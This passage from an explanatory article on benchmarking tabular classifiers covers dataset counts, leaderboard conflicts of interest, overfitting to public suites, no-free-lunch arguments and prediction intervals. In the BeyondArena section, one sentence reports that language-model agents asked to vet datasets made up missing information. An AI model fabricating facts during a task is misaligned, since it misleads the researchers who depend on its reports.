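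In their main example, they tolerate a distance of up to 0.31, which is the distance between two single-dataset studies whose rankings disagree on 5% of pairs. A study is large enough if two studies of its size would be within this distance of each other 95% of the time.

They tried this on published results for encoders, which turn categories such as "renter" or "owner" into numbers that a classifier can use. They simulated a study that added ten datasets at a time. After 20 datasets, they estimated that 13 would have been enough, and after both 30 and 40 they estimated 12. A research team could use the same procedure to decide when to stop adding datasets.

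The figure of 13 doesn't mean that 13 datasets can identify the best method, because the distance compares the mix of rankings in two studies, and a mix can repeat even if it has no consistent winner. Suppose the order of eight methods were random on every dataset. By Matteucci and Neumann's formula, the average squared distance between two studies would fall within the squared tolerance once each had eight datasets. The two studies would have similar mixes of rankings but probably different winners.

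Matteucci, Arzamasov and Böhm (2023) tested agreement on an overall ranking more directly in an earlier study of the same encoders, *A benchmark of categorical encoders for binary classification*. They repeatedly drew two non-overlapping groups of datasets, ranked 32 encoders on each group, and compared the two rankings. The full rankings agreed more as the groups grew, but agreement on the top encoders did not always improve, and the researchers concluded that even 25 datasets may not make a result repeatable. Agreement was lowest with decision trees, the classifier used in the example where 13 datasets were enough. The number of datasets needed therefore depends on whether researchers want to describe how rankings vary or to name a winner.

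### More datasets from the wrong population

All these calculations treat the datasets as random draws from the population of interest. If they aren't, a larger suite gives a more precise estimate for a different population. Matteucci and Neumann note that their estimates apply to new datasets only if the original pool is representative.

Suppose that method A beats method B by 6 points on wide tables and loses by 2 points on narrow ones, and that the target population contains equal numbers of each. A's true average lead is 2 points. But wide tables are easier to find in repositories, so they make up 80% of the suite, where A's expected lead is 4.4 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 7 points, studies of two sizes would typically report the following (all figures invented):

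| Datasets in the suite | Typical estimate of A's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.4 points | 1.7 to 7.1 |
| 2,500 | 4.4 points | 4.1 to 4.7 |

Only the smaller study's interval includes the true value of 2. Adding datasets reduced the random error by a factor of ten but did not change the selection bias.

A large suite makes some biases easier to correct. If the researchers know that width matters and that half of the target population is narrow, they can average the narrow and wide datasets separately and give the two averages equal weight, which brings the estimate back to 2 points. With 2,500 datasets, they would have 500 narrow ones, compared with five in the smaller study. But they can correct only for properties that they have measured and whose frequency in the target population they know. If the missing datasets are ones that companies never publish, reweighting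 the published ones may not help.

Another check is to compare suites that researchers selected in different ways, because they are less likely to share the same biases. TabPFNv2 led on TabArena's smaller datasets and also had the best average rank among untuned methods on the smaller tables in OmniTabBench, whose datasets were selected very differently. This agreement is better evidence for TabPFNv2 on small tables than another thousand datasets from either suite would be. The evidence is still weaker than it could be, because both suites draw on OpenML, UCI and Kaggle, and because TabPFN's scores partly determined which datasets entered OmniTabBench.

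## Who runs the comparison, and what repeated use does to it

The person who chooses the datasets, the settings and the rule for combining results often has a method of their own in the comparison. Public leaderboards also let developers test a model on the same datasets repeatedly while they improve it, until the model suits those datasets better than it suits new ones.

### Neutral comparison studies

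Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, complained that most articles introduce new methods, while many journals give little consideration to studies that only compare existing ones. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, list three conditions for a neutral study. Its main purpose must be the comparison. Its authors must have no favourite method and, as a group, must know all the methods about equally well. They must choose the datasets, methods and measures on rational grounds.

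The second condition covers skill as well as motive. A researcher with nothing to promote can still get better results from a method they have used for years than from one they have just started using. Few teams know a dozen methods equally well, and Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier admit that the conditions are very hard to meet. They mention one good solution, in which experts in two rival ways of fitting curves, splines and fractional polynomials, wrote a comparison together. TabArena partly follows this approach by using search spaces from the methods' developers.

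The 2014 study of 179 classifiers is fairly close to neutral. Its purpose was to compare classifiers, and a neural network that its own authors had designed finished last in its family.

### One study, 288 rankings

Neutral researchers still have to make choices that others could reasonably make differently. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such choices matter. They took the results of a 2020 study that compared 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients on 18 datasets, and varied four choices:

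| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or about half of them, with low or high values of one of four properties (such as the number of patients) | 9 |
| Measure | Error of the predicted probabilities, or how well a method orders patients by risk | 2 |
| Failed runs | For example, use the average of the successful runs, or the score of random prediction | 4 |
| Combining datasets | Mean, median, mean rank, or number of first places | 4 |

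Together these give 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and four more came second at best. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, is a baseline that ignores all patient features, and it ranked as high as third. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

No honest researcher would try all 288 combinations and publish the best, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a milder process. In it, a researcher who favours one method starts from the original design and goes through the four choices in turn, keeping whichever option helps that method most. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes to the original design.

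The choice of measure and datasets affected the ranking most. The treatment of failed runs and the rule for combining datasets usually mattered less. When the researchers drew random subsets of the 18 datasets, smaller subsets gave more varied rankings.

The ranking in the original study was unusually easy to change, because many of the methods performed about equally well and their scores differed widely between datasets. A tiny change in a method's score could move it up several places. In the 2014 study, by contrast, no way of handling failed runs would bring 1R, a program that uses only one column, near the top. Nießl and colleagues say that their figures don't carry over to other studies. Their experiment also shows only what researchers could do, since it didn't measure how often they do it.

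They suggest that researchers label the methods A, B and C until the analysis is finished, so that nobody knows which one a decision helps. They also suggest registering the plan before running anything, reporting how the ranking changes under other reasonable choices, and publishing the code so that readers can test others.

### Exploratory results presented as confirmation

In an exploratory experiment, researchers look for patterns and may change their plans as they go. In a confirmatory one, they test a claim they settled on beforehand, using data that did not suggest it. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* that most experiments in the field are exploratory but that researchers present them as confirmatory. The over-optimistic conclusions they point to include those about medical prediction, where a 2019 review found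 no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression.

They are most doubtful about comparisons in papers that introduce a new method. In these papers, researchers know some methods better than others, as Bagnall and Cawley warned. They also often use few datasets and may choose ones that suit the new method. The results may still be useful as a reason to test the method further.

The 2014 finding about random forests was exploratory because the same 121 datasets were used both to identify the winner and to support the claim that it was best. Wainer's later experiment is good evidence that the result did not come from faulty tuning, but because it reused most of the data, it is much weaker evidence that the result would hold on other datasets.

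### TabArena from September to November 2026

Most published accounts of who leads TabArena come from companies with a model on it. On 14 September 2026, Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, a version available only from the company, ranked first of 89 methods with an Elo rating of 1910. In the same month, Google's report *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) ranked the company's own TabFM-Auto first of 67 configurations. TabFM-Auto uses a language model to build new features for each dataset. Neither company's results table included the other's strongest system, so both could truthfully report a first place.

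Three later reports include newer rivals. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published a table of 99 entries from October, in which their own model came eleventh. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) and Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) followed in November. These are the Elo ratings they give for five foundation models in their standard versions, with gaps where a report's figures don't cover a model:

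| Source | Results from | LimiX-2 | Kumo-Tabular | Seldon | TabPFN-3.5 | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TabPFN-3.5* | 14 September | | | | 1866 | 1780 |
| Cheng and colleagues | October | 1948 | 1957 | | 1859 | 1781 |
| *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* | November | 1952 | 1962 | | | |
| *Seldon TFM family* | 16 November | 1998 | 1971 | 1904 | | |

TabPFN-3.5's rating hardly changed, but it lost its place because stronger models arrived. By 16 November, a newer version of LimiX-2 led the 109 entries and Seldon ranked fourth.

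The order at the top is uncertain. In Nvidia's report, Kumo-Tabular is ten points ahead of LimiX-2, but its rating has a range of 1862 to 2124. It also won 49% of its direct comparisons with LimiX-2. In the October table, Kumo-Tabular led on Elo, while LimiX-2 led on improvability (3.3% against 4.4%; lower is better). Seldon's confidence interval overlapped those of all three entries above it.

Ratings from different tables are not comparable, because they depend on which opponents each table includes. TabFM has 1781 points among the 99 entries in October but 1883 in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which covers 37 selected methods on the same 51 datasets. An older model, TabPFN-3, rises by almost the same amount, from 1626 to 1729. The gap between the two is about 155 points in both tables, so comparing models within one table gives a much steadier result.

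It also matters who ran the model. Seldon's entries on the official board are marked as verified, but Neuralk-AI's strongest model, Seldon+, is not on that board. The company ranked it second on TabArena's classification datasets in its own run, which scored every dataset by ROC AUC. TabArena itself uses log-loss for datasets with more than two classes.

Reports like these also divide suites into many groups of datasets. Neuralk-AI mentions, for instance, that Seldon ranks first on ten very small multi-class datasets with few columns, taken from another public suite. With enough such groups, a good model will come first in some by luck, much as most methods in the survival study came first under some combination of choices.

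### Maintainers who also compete

TabArena has seven authors. Five (Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker, Andrej Tschalzev, David Salinas and Frank Hutter) are on the contributor list of *TabPFN-3.5*, which names Hutter as a founder of Prior Labs. A sixth, David Holzmüller, helped develop two other competitors, RealMLP and TabICLv2. TabArena's page on the hosting site Hugging Face lists Purucker as the person who updates the leaderboard.

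Four of TabArena's seven authors are also listed as authors on *TabPFN-3*, which describes TabArena as the work of open-source contributors "from a wide range of institutions". Both author lists are public, but a reader who didn't compare them could assume the leaderboard is independent.

TabArena does not meet the second condition for neutrality, but that doesn't mean its results are biased. In the October table, which uses TabArena's data and rules, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 rank above TabPFN-3.5. Outsiders can also check the calculations because, as Oh notes, the code and precomputed results have an open licence. *FTFM* (2026), a report on another foundation model, recomputes the classification ranking from the published result for each train-test split.

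Judgements about the protocol are harder to check. When the Prior Labs team compared speeds, they found that TabArena's code included loading time in the foundation models' timings that was unrelated to running them. They removed it for nine models, including Google's, and timed these again, but kept the old timings for trees and other neural networks. Their reasons are sensible and the change helped rivals too, but it made foundation models look faster compared with everything else. A team with no foundation model of its own would have been better placed to decide whether to make the change.

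### Fitting methods to a public suite

Suppose a leaderboard scores predictions on 2,000 cases whose classes are coin flips, so no method can be expected to do better than 50%. Someone submits 500 sets of random guesses, keeps the 250 or so that scored above 50%, and submits their majority vote. By a rough calculation, the vote would be right on about 61% of those 2,000 cases and on 50% of any new ones. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulates attacks of this kind, building on one Blum and Hardt described in 2015.

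Something similar can happen slowly to TabArena without an attack. Its datasets are public, including the classes of the test cases, so developers can score as many versions of a model as they like and submit only the best. Many foundation models, including TabFM and Seldon, learn only from synthetic tables, so they can't have memorized the test cases. But their developers can still use benchmark scores to choose the architecture, the kind of synthetic tables and the default settings.

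Some developers describe using a benchmark suite while developing their methods. TabPack's developers changed one step to improve its results on TabArena, and Cheng and colleagues used TabArena to measure how much each of their changes contributed. The Prior Labs team adjusted its synthetic tables towards kinds of data on which BeyondArena, a newer suite of 142 datasets, had shown foundation models to be weak. That may well help users who have such data. But a higher score can come from either a real improvement or a lucky fit to the suite.

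*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) provides the closest available measurement of how much luck can inflate a score. Across 2,047 two-class tabular datasets, picking the configuration with the best test score raised the reported ROC AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with correct cross-validation. Most of this increase came from noise, though part reflected real differences between the algorithms.

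The effect on a leaderboard should be much smaller, because Roth picked a configuration separately for each dataset, while a developer submits one model for the whole suite. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions, and chance independently moves each version's ROC AUC on each dataset by 0.01 (an invented figure). On a single dataset, the top-scoring version would look about 0.019 better than it is, but on average over TabArena's 30 two-class datasets, it would look only about 0.003 better. That would hardly matter to a lender, but it could easily decide first place, since the top two entries on those datasets were 0.0001 apart in Oh's comparison.

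### What would count as evidence

The direct test would be to collect new datasets by TabArena's criteria after the models are final, and run everything again. It would be evidence of overfitting if models developed with TabArena in mind lost much of their lead over older methods, such as default CatBoost, on equally difficult new datasets. A fall in all the scores would not be enough. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure. Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth takes this as a sign that years of reuse had inflated the old scores, but Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder, and the models stayed in nearly the same order.

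There appears to be no published test of this kind for TabArena or any other tabular suite, so nobody knows how much of the recent progress on TabArena's leaderboard is adaptation to its 51 datasets.

Results on other suites give some indirect evidence. In October, Kumo-Tabular led on both TabArena and BeyondArena. LimiX-2 was second on TabArena, 9 Elo points behind, but seventh on BeyondArena, 141 points behind. This looks like overfitting to TabArena, but it is also plausible that LimiX-2 couldn't run on some of BeyondArena's datasets, which have much larger tables. Both suites give a model that can't run on a dataset the default random forest's score. LimiX-2's mean rank on BeyondArena was 13.1, but its harmonic mean rank, which gives most weight to its best results, was 3.1. It must have ranked at or near the top on many datasets and far down on others, which is consistent with failing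 to run on some of them.

TabBench-Bio, a suite of 46 biomedical tables, is a better check on the leaders because a separate group maintains it. On 13 November, Kumo-Tabular ranked first on it, Seldon third and TabPFN-3.5 sixth, with overlapping confidence intervals. These models therefore do well outside TabArena too. But the biomedical tables are unusual, with 100 training rows each and often thousands of columns, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on the lender's data.

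Results from a company's private suite are harder to interpret. Seldon won 35% to 38% of its comparisons with Kumo-Tabular on TabArena and on BeyondArena's datasets with random splits, but 54% on TabBench, which Neuralk-AI built and runs. Seldon may have become fitted to TabBench, or Kumo-Tabular to the public suites. Seldon may also be better suited to TabBench's mix of datasets, since they are all classification tasks.

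Published code and shared protocols make it easier to find mistakes and compare models on equal terms, but they don't prevent developers from choosing the version that scores best. New suites help for a while. BeyondArena's paper appeared in June 2026, and by September the Prior Labs team had used its findings to design a model. A suite that a neutral group kept secret, with a limit on how often each developer could submit, would help for longer. The lender's 1,000 loans are already a small secret test set, since no developer has seen them.

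## What results on tested datasets imply for a new one

The lender's 1,000 loans are in no benchmark suite, so any conclusion about them has to be inferred from results on other datasets. A well-known sceptical argument holds that this inference is worthless. Its first premise is the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that all classifiers are equally accurate on unseen cases if we average over every possible way of assigning classes to those cases. The second premise is that all these assignments count equally, since nobody knows in advance which one is true. If both premises hold, a classifier's success on past datasets is no reason to expect success on the next.

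### The theorem on three kinds of applicant

Suppose applicants differ only in whether they have missed no payments, one, or two or more, and everyone in the same group has the same outcome. With two possible outcomes, there are eight ways to label the three groups. The training data cover the first two groups, and a classifier has to predict the outcome of the third. A copying classifier predicts the outcome of applicants with one missed payment, the most similar group in the training data, and a contrary classifier predicts the opposite.

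| Labeling | None (seen) | One (seen) | Two or more (unseen) | Copying classifier | Contrary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | repaid | repaid | right | wrong |
| 2 | repaid | repaid | defaulted | wrong | right |
| 3 | repaid | defaulted | repaid | wrong | right |
| 4 | repaid | defaulted | defaulted | right | wrong |
| 5 | defaulted | repaid | repaid | right | wrong |
| 6 | defaulted | repaid | defaulted | wrong | right |
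| 7 | defaulted | defaulted | repaid | wrong | right |
| 8 | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted | right | wrong |

Each classifier is right under four of the eight labelings, and no classifier could do better. Any training data fit exactly two labelings, which differ only in the third column, so any prediction is right under one and wrong under the other.

The same reasoning works with more cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with eight kinds of case, six of them seen. The two unseen kinds can be labeled in four ways. Any classifier gets both right under one labeling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its accuracy on them again averages 50%. Wolpert's theorem also covers partly random outcomes. It applies to accuracy, but not necessarily to other measures.

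### Do all labelings count equally?

Nobody disputes the mathematics, so the argument depends on the second premise, that every labeling deserves equal weight. Giving them equal weight amounts to deciding each outcome by a fair coin. If 500 applicants with five missed payments had all defaulted, an applicant with six would still have an even chance of repaying. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore object that equal weighting assumes nobody can learn anything from data. Under that assumption, all classifiers are equally good because none can predict new outcomes better than chance.

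Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to compress real labels to test whether they look like coin flips. A list of 1,000 coin flips takes about 1,000 bits to store, and at most one such list in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Labels with a learnable pattern take less space, because a trained model can help encode them. A label takes −log₂ *p* bits if the model gave it probability *p*. If a model gave a probability of 0.9 to the true outcome of each of 1,000 loans, the outcomes would take about 152 bits, plus the space for the model itself.

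Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of tabular datasets from OpenML. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels took up far less space than random labels would. They also turned tables into images, with one pixel per column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs, which still predicted the classes well.

The older benchmark results also contradict the coin-flip assumption. On Holte's chess endgames, C4 correctly classified 99% of the cases that were not in its training data. If the labels had been coin flips, it would have scored about 50%.

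All this shows that real data contain patterns, but not which classifier finds them best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) makes a similar point about algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem. Showing that some problems are more common in the real world than others isn't enough, because one also has to show that the common problems suit the algorithm. Wolpert adds that the theorem uses equal weighting only as a tool for comparing algorithms and was never meant to recommend it.

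In 1996, Wolpert put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a particular classifier. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead put it on anyone who assigns weights to all possible labelings, and they doubt that such weights mean anything. They accept a weaker result, that for every classifier there is some task on which it does badly and another classifier does well. This result is a good reason not to expect one classifier to do best on every task. But it implies only that random forests do badly on some conceivable task, not that they do badly on the lender's loans.

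The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't predict that different classifiers will win on different real datasets, as they did in StatLog. Real datasets are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so a single classifier could win on every real dataset and do badly only on data that nobody will ever meet. Changing winners don't confirm the theorem either, because they can come from small test sets or from real differences between tasks. If all labelings were equally likely, no classifier would beat guessing on unseen cases except by luck.

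### The same argument against cross-validation

The sceptical argument against benchmarks, if it worked, would also undermine the alternative a sceptic might recommend, which is for the lender to compare classifiers on its own loans. Choosing a classifier by cross-validation and then training it is a rule for turning training data into predictions, so the theorem applies to it. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the classifier with the *worst* cross-validation score. Averaged over all labelings, the two are equally accurate on unseen cases. Zhu and Rohwer (1996) worked through numerical examples of the problem in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*.

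Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why cross-validation is still the sensible choice. In a simplified version, the lender trains *m* classifiers on half of its *n* loans and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. Suppose that all loans, including future ones, are independent draws from the same source. Then the expected error rate of the chosen model is higher than that of the best candidate by at most

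√(ln *m* / *n*).

The upper limit on this loss is 5.6 percentage points for 12 classifiers and the lender's 800 loans outside the test set, and 0.56 points for 80,000 loans. The usual loss is smaller. By the same mathematics, the performance of the classifier chosen by anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst candidate as the data grow.

This guarantee holds for any labeling, yet it is consistent with the theorem because nearly all possible labelings look like coin flips. On those, the best and worst candidates are both wrong about half the time, so the lender's choice makes no difference. Cross-validation helps when some candidates are better than others.

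Wolpert is not satisfied with guarantees of this kind. They fix the labeling and average over the training data it might have produced, whereas the lender has the data and doesn't know the labeling. Wolpert argues that to infer the labeling from the data, the lender must assume something about which labelings are likely. But he also finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and observes that nobody debates the assumption behind ordinary cross-validation.

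Cross-validation therefore needs an assumption too, namely that future applicants resemble past ones. Benchmark evidence needs a similar assumption about datasets.

### Exchangeable datasets

Statisticians who combine medical trials face the same problem, because they want to predict a treatment's effect in a setting that no trial has covered. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, discuss an assumption that allows this inference, called exchangeability. Effects are exchangeable if swapping the labels on the trials would not change what we expect of the effects before seeing the results.

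In a benchmark study, the effect is classifier A's lead over classifier B on a dataset. These leads can differ widely and still be exchangeable if nobody can tell in advance which datasets will have the large ones. For the lender, exchangeability means assuming that its own dataset could just as well have been in the suite.

Exchangeability is a judgement that doesn't require the datasets to have been drawn at random. Higgins and colleagues point out that nobody samples medical trials from a population of trials either, since researchers design each one in the light of earlier results. But selection bias in a suite can make the judgement unreasonable, for example if its curators kept only datasets that favour A.

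Knowledge about the new dataset can also make it unreasonable to assume exchangeability. Random forests did comparatively poorly against logistic regression on tables with few columns, so the lender, with three columns, should expect a smaller lead for the forest than the average in Couronné and colleagues' study. For such cases, Higgins and colleagues suggest partial exchangeability, which means treating the effects as exchangeable after allowing for the known difference.

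A third problem is that developers may have already tuned their methods on the tested datasets. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) points out that researchers often select methods and hyperparameters that do well on a benchmark, without collecting new data from the same kind of problem. This makes it hard to say what population the scores represent. Any part of A's lead that comes from a lucky fit to the benchmark won't carry over even to a very similar dataset.

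The lender's assumption, that its table resembles the tested ones in whatever affects A's lead, is still much more modest than the assumption that the future will resemble the past. David Hume argued that logic can't prove the broader assumption, and that defending it from past experience would be circular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who reply that inferences don't all rest on that one assumption, but each on a specific one that people can examine. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the lender's assumption needs a justification too, and that the justification will rest on further assumptions. This is the general problem of induction, and it applies equally to all inferences from experience, including those about classifiers.

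Exchangeability alone supports some predictions. If 100 tested datasets and a new one are exchangeable, the new lead is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the leads are sorted by size. It therefore has a 96% chance (97 in 101) of falling between the second-lowest and second-highest of the 100 measured leads. A's chance of winning on the new dataset is roughly the share of tested datasets on which it won. The top random forest and support vector machine of 2014 split their datasets almost evenly, so each would have about an even chance of beating the other on a new one.

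### A clear average lead, an uncertain next dataset

Suppose A beats B by an average of 1 percentage point over 100 datasets, and its lead has a standard deviation of 4 points across them. The standard error of the average is 4/√100, or 0.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. If the datasets are exchangeable with those in the target population, A is very probably better on average in that population too.

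But the lender has only one dataset. If the leads follow a normal distribution, A's chance of winning on it is only about 60%, because zero is just a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. The 95% prediction interval, which is meant to contain the lead on a single new dataset, is

average lead ± *t* × √(standard deviation² + standard error²),

where *t* is about 2 for 100 datasets. It runs from about −7 to +9 points. Higgins and colleagues proposed an interval of this form for the effect in a new medical trial.

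Testing more datasets narrows the confidence interval but hardly changes the prediction interval. With 10,000 datasets, the confidence interval would be 0.92 to 1.08, but the prediction interval would still be about −7 to +9, and A's chance of winning on a new dataset would still be about 60%. A would need an average lead of 6.6 points, with the same spread, to have a 95% chance of winning.

In the comparison of random forests with logistic regression, the forest's average lead was 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 6.7. The confidence interval lay entirely above zero, which leaves little doubt that the forest is better on average. By the formula above, the prediction interval for a new dataset runs from about −10 to +16. If the leads were normally distributed with this mean and standard deviation, the forest would win on 67% of datasets, and it actually won on 69%.

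Reporting only the average and its confidence interval can therefore mislead. Higgins and colleagues show this with eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results differed no more than chance would explain. They then invented 80 trials with the same average and standard error as the real ones, but with results that varied widely in size and direction. A doctor could expect the first treatment to have much the same effect in a new setting, but could not expect this of the second.

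Someone who has to choose without further tests should pick A because its average is better. In the invented example, always using A loses about 1.1 points per dataset compared with using the better classifier each time, while always using B loses about 2.1. A company that will run the same classifier on thousands of customers' tables can expect to gain close to the full point per table on average by choosing A, but the lender could easily be one of the 40% for whom B is better.

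The formula for a prediction interval assumes a normal distribution, so a few datasets with huge differences can make the interval misleading, as *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when these intervals have the right coverage on average.

The measured spread also includes noise, because each lead comes from a limited number of test cases. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the true leads would have a standard deviation of √(4² − 2²), or about 3.5 points. A's chance of being truly better on the next dataset would be 61% instead of 60%. The correction would be larger if the scores were noisier.

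### The hierarchical Bayesian comparison

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, developed a method that separates noise from real variation between datasets. Their hierarchical model has two levels. At the lower level, the cross-validation results on each dataset vary around that dataset's true lead. These results are correlated because their training sets overlap, and the model allows for this. At the upper level, the true leads follow a Student distribution around an average for the whole population of datasets. This distribution resembles a normal distribution but can allow for more extreme values.

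The model estimates both levels together, so the results on each dataset influence the estimates for the others. It pulls extreme leads towards the average, more strongly when the scores are noisy. In the invented example, where the noise is 2 points, a measured lead of 9 points would become an estimate of about 7. In simulations with 50 datasets, this adjustment reduced the average squared error of the estimated leads by two thirds.

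Corani and colleagues also treat two classifiers as practically equivalent when they differ by less than 1 percentage point, though they say that researchers can choose another limit. In the invented example, A has about a 50% chance of being better by more than a point on the next dataset, B has about a 31% chance, and there is about a 19% chance that the two are practically equivalent.

The published figures are not these chances, although readers could easily take them for that. The method draws thousands of plausible versions of the upper level, computes the three chances under each, and records which outcome is the most likely. It then reports how often each outcome came first. Corani and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three draws:

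| | A better by over 1 point | Practically equivalent | B better by over 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 8% | 90% | 2% |
| Draw 2 | 5% | 67% | 28% |
| Draw 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reported figure (how often each is most likely) | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Average chance on the next dataset | 38% | 52% | 10% |

B's reported figure is zero, although it has a 10% chance of winning on the next dataset. The gap is much wider in the invented example. A win for A is the most likely outcome in almost every draw there, because A's average lead is almost certainly positive. A's reported figure would therefore be about 99%, but its chance of beating B by more than a point on the lender's dataset is about 50%. The lender needs each outcome's average chance across the draws, which researchers can also calculate.

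The hierarchical model is most useful for recognizing differences too small to matter. Corani and colleagues compared five classifiers, including J48 and a variant that adds extra branches to the finished tree, on 54 datasets. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test found a highly significant difference between these two because the variant did better on most datasets. The hierarchical model's figure for practical equivalence was 100%, because nearly all the differences were tiny. The conclusion was the same when the limit for a negligible difference was half a percentage point.

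Simulations showed the same contrast. When two classifiers differed by half a point on average over 50 datasets, the signed-rank test gave a significant result in about 25% of runs. The hierarchical model never indicated a practical difference, and it indicated equivalence in about 40% of runs. Because it is more conservative, it also misses real differences just above the limit more often.

Some comparisons remain undecided. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on these methods, compares J48 with AODE, an extension of naive Bayes, on the same 54 datasets. The hierarchical model gave a 46% probability that AODE was better, 51% that the two were practically equivalent and 3% that J48 was better. A simpler Bayesian test, which uses only the average result on each dataset, gave AODE 91%. The tutorial attributes such disagreements to noise in the cross-validation results, which the simpler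 test ignores, and prefers the hierarchical model. That model's results also depend on its assumptions. In one of Corani and colleagues' comparisons, changing the assumption about extreme values raised the highest probability from 87% to 95%, their usual threshold for a firm conclusion.

### The favourite among many classifiers

When a study compares many classifiers, even the one most likely to win on the next dataset may have a low chance of doing so. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, asks which classifiers could be the true favourite, given the luck in a limited number of datasets. The method keeps every classifier whose share of first places is close enough to the leader's. For a leader with share *p* on *N* datasets, the margin at 95% confidence is approximately

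2 × 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

Painsky also derives a more exact margin for small samples and applies it to the 36 R programs in the 2014 study. Random forest came first on 26% of the datasets, AdaBoost (a boosting method) on 14% and nearest neighbours on 8%. The approximate margin is 16 points, so AdaBoost could still be the program most likely to come first on a new dataset, but nearest neighbours could not. The more exact margin leads to the same conclusion. Random forest is the best single guess, but some other program was more accurate on about three datasets in four.

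On TabZilla's 36 datasets, CatBoost and XGBoost each had 27% of the first places. The approximate margin is 29 percentage points, more than either leader's share. Painsky's method therefore could not rule out any classifier as the most likely to come first on the next dataset, even one that had never come first.

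## When the new task differs in kind

A suite may contain only small tables with randomly chosen test cases, while the new model must predict for next year's applicants, predict for a hospital that supplied no training data, or learn from a million rows. It is then hard to defend the assumption that the new dataset could just as well have been in the suite. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the usual ranking holds on such tasks and within a single field. According to an older argument, the differences between good classifiers hardly matter on real tasks.

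### The application determines the split

Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, describe two analysts who have the same table of transactions. One looks for past frauds that nobody has noticed. The transactions to be checked come from the same period as the labelled ones, so a random split matches the task well, and a temporal split would make the model look worse than it is. The other analyst wants to block fraud as it happens and needs a temporal split, in which every test transaction is later than all the training transactions. With a random split, the model could learn a new kind of fraud from June cases and be tested on May cases, so its score would be too high.

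A grouped split puts all rows from each entity in either training or testing. It suits a model that will diagnose patients at a hospital absent from its training data, or use all of a new customer's transactions to predict whether that customer is a fraudster. The lender needs a temporal split because it will use its model on future applicants. If the lender planned to expand into another country and had loan data from several, it would want to test on a country left out of training.

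The wrong split can change the ranking as well as the scores. Purucker and colleagues ran six methods on two datasets that need grouped splits, then repeated the experiment with random splits. In the musk dataset, the task is to predict whether a molecule smells of musk, and each molecule has several rows, one for each shape it can take. With random splits, almost every method made no errors, presumably because the training data contained other shapes of the same molecules. The other dataset, about how long programs take to solve logic problems, also became much easier.

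Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.60 between the two rankings on musk and 0.49 on the logic problems. About 20% of the pairs therefore changed order on musk and about 25% on the logic problems. Both datasets were picked as examples, so the typical effect may be smaller.

On temporal and grouped datasets, linear models and LightGBM predicted considerably better when they were tuned on validation cases that, like the test cases, were later in time or from separate groups. Extremely randomized trees, a relative of the random forest, hardly benefited.

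### BeyondArena

Purucker and colleagues built BeyondArena to cover the tasks that TabArena leaves out. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Most of the others were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or came from work unrelated to prediction. At least one of four curators reviewed each of the 142, and two or more reviewed 51% of them. The team also tried using language-model agents to select datasets, but repositories rarely recorded the necessary information, and the agents made it up or judged badly. This is a reason to be cautious about OmniTabBench, which relied on a language model to read its dataset descriptions.

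Of the 142 datasets, 103 have random splits, 21 temporal and 18 grouped. For each temporal dataset, the curators decided how far ahead the application has to predict. They trained on everything before a cut-off date, tested on the period after it, and repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

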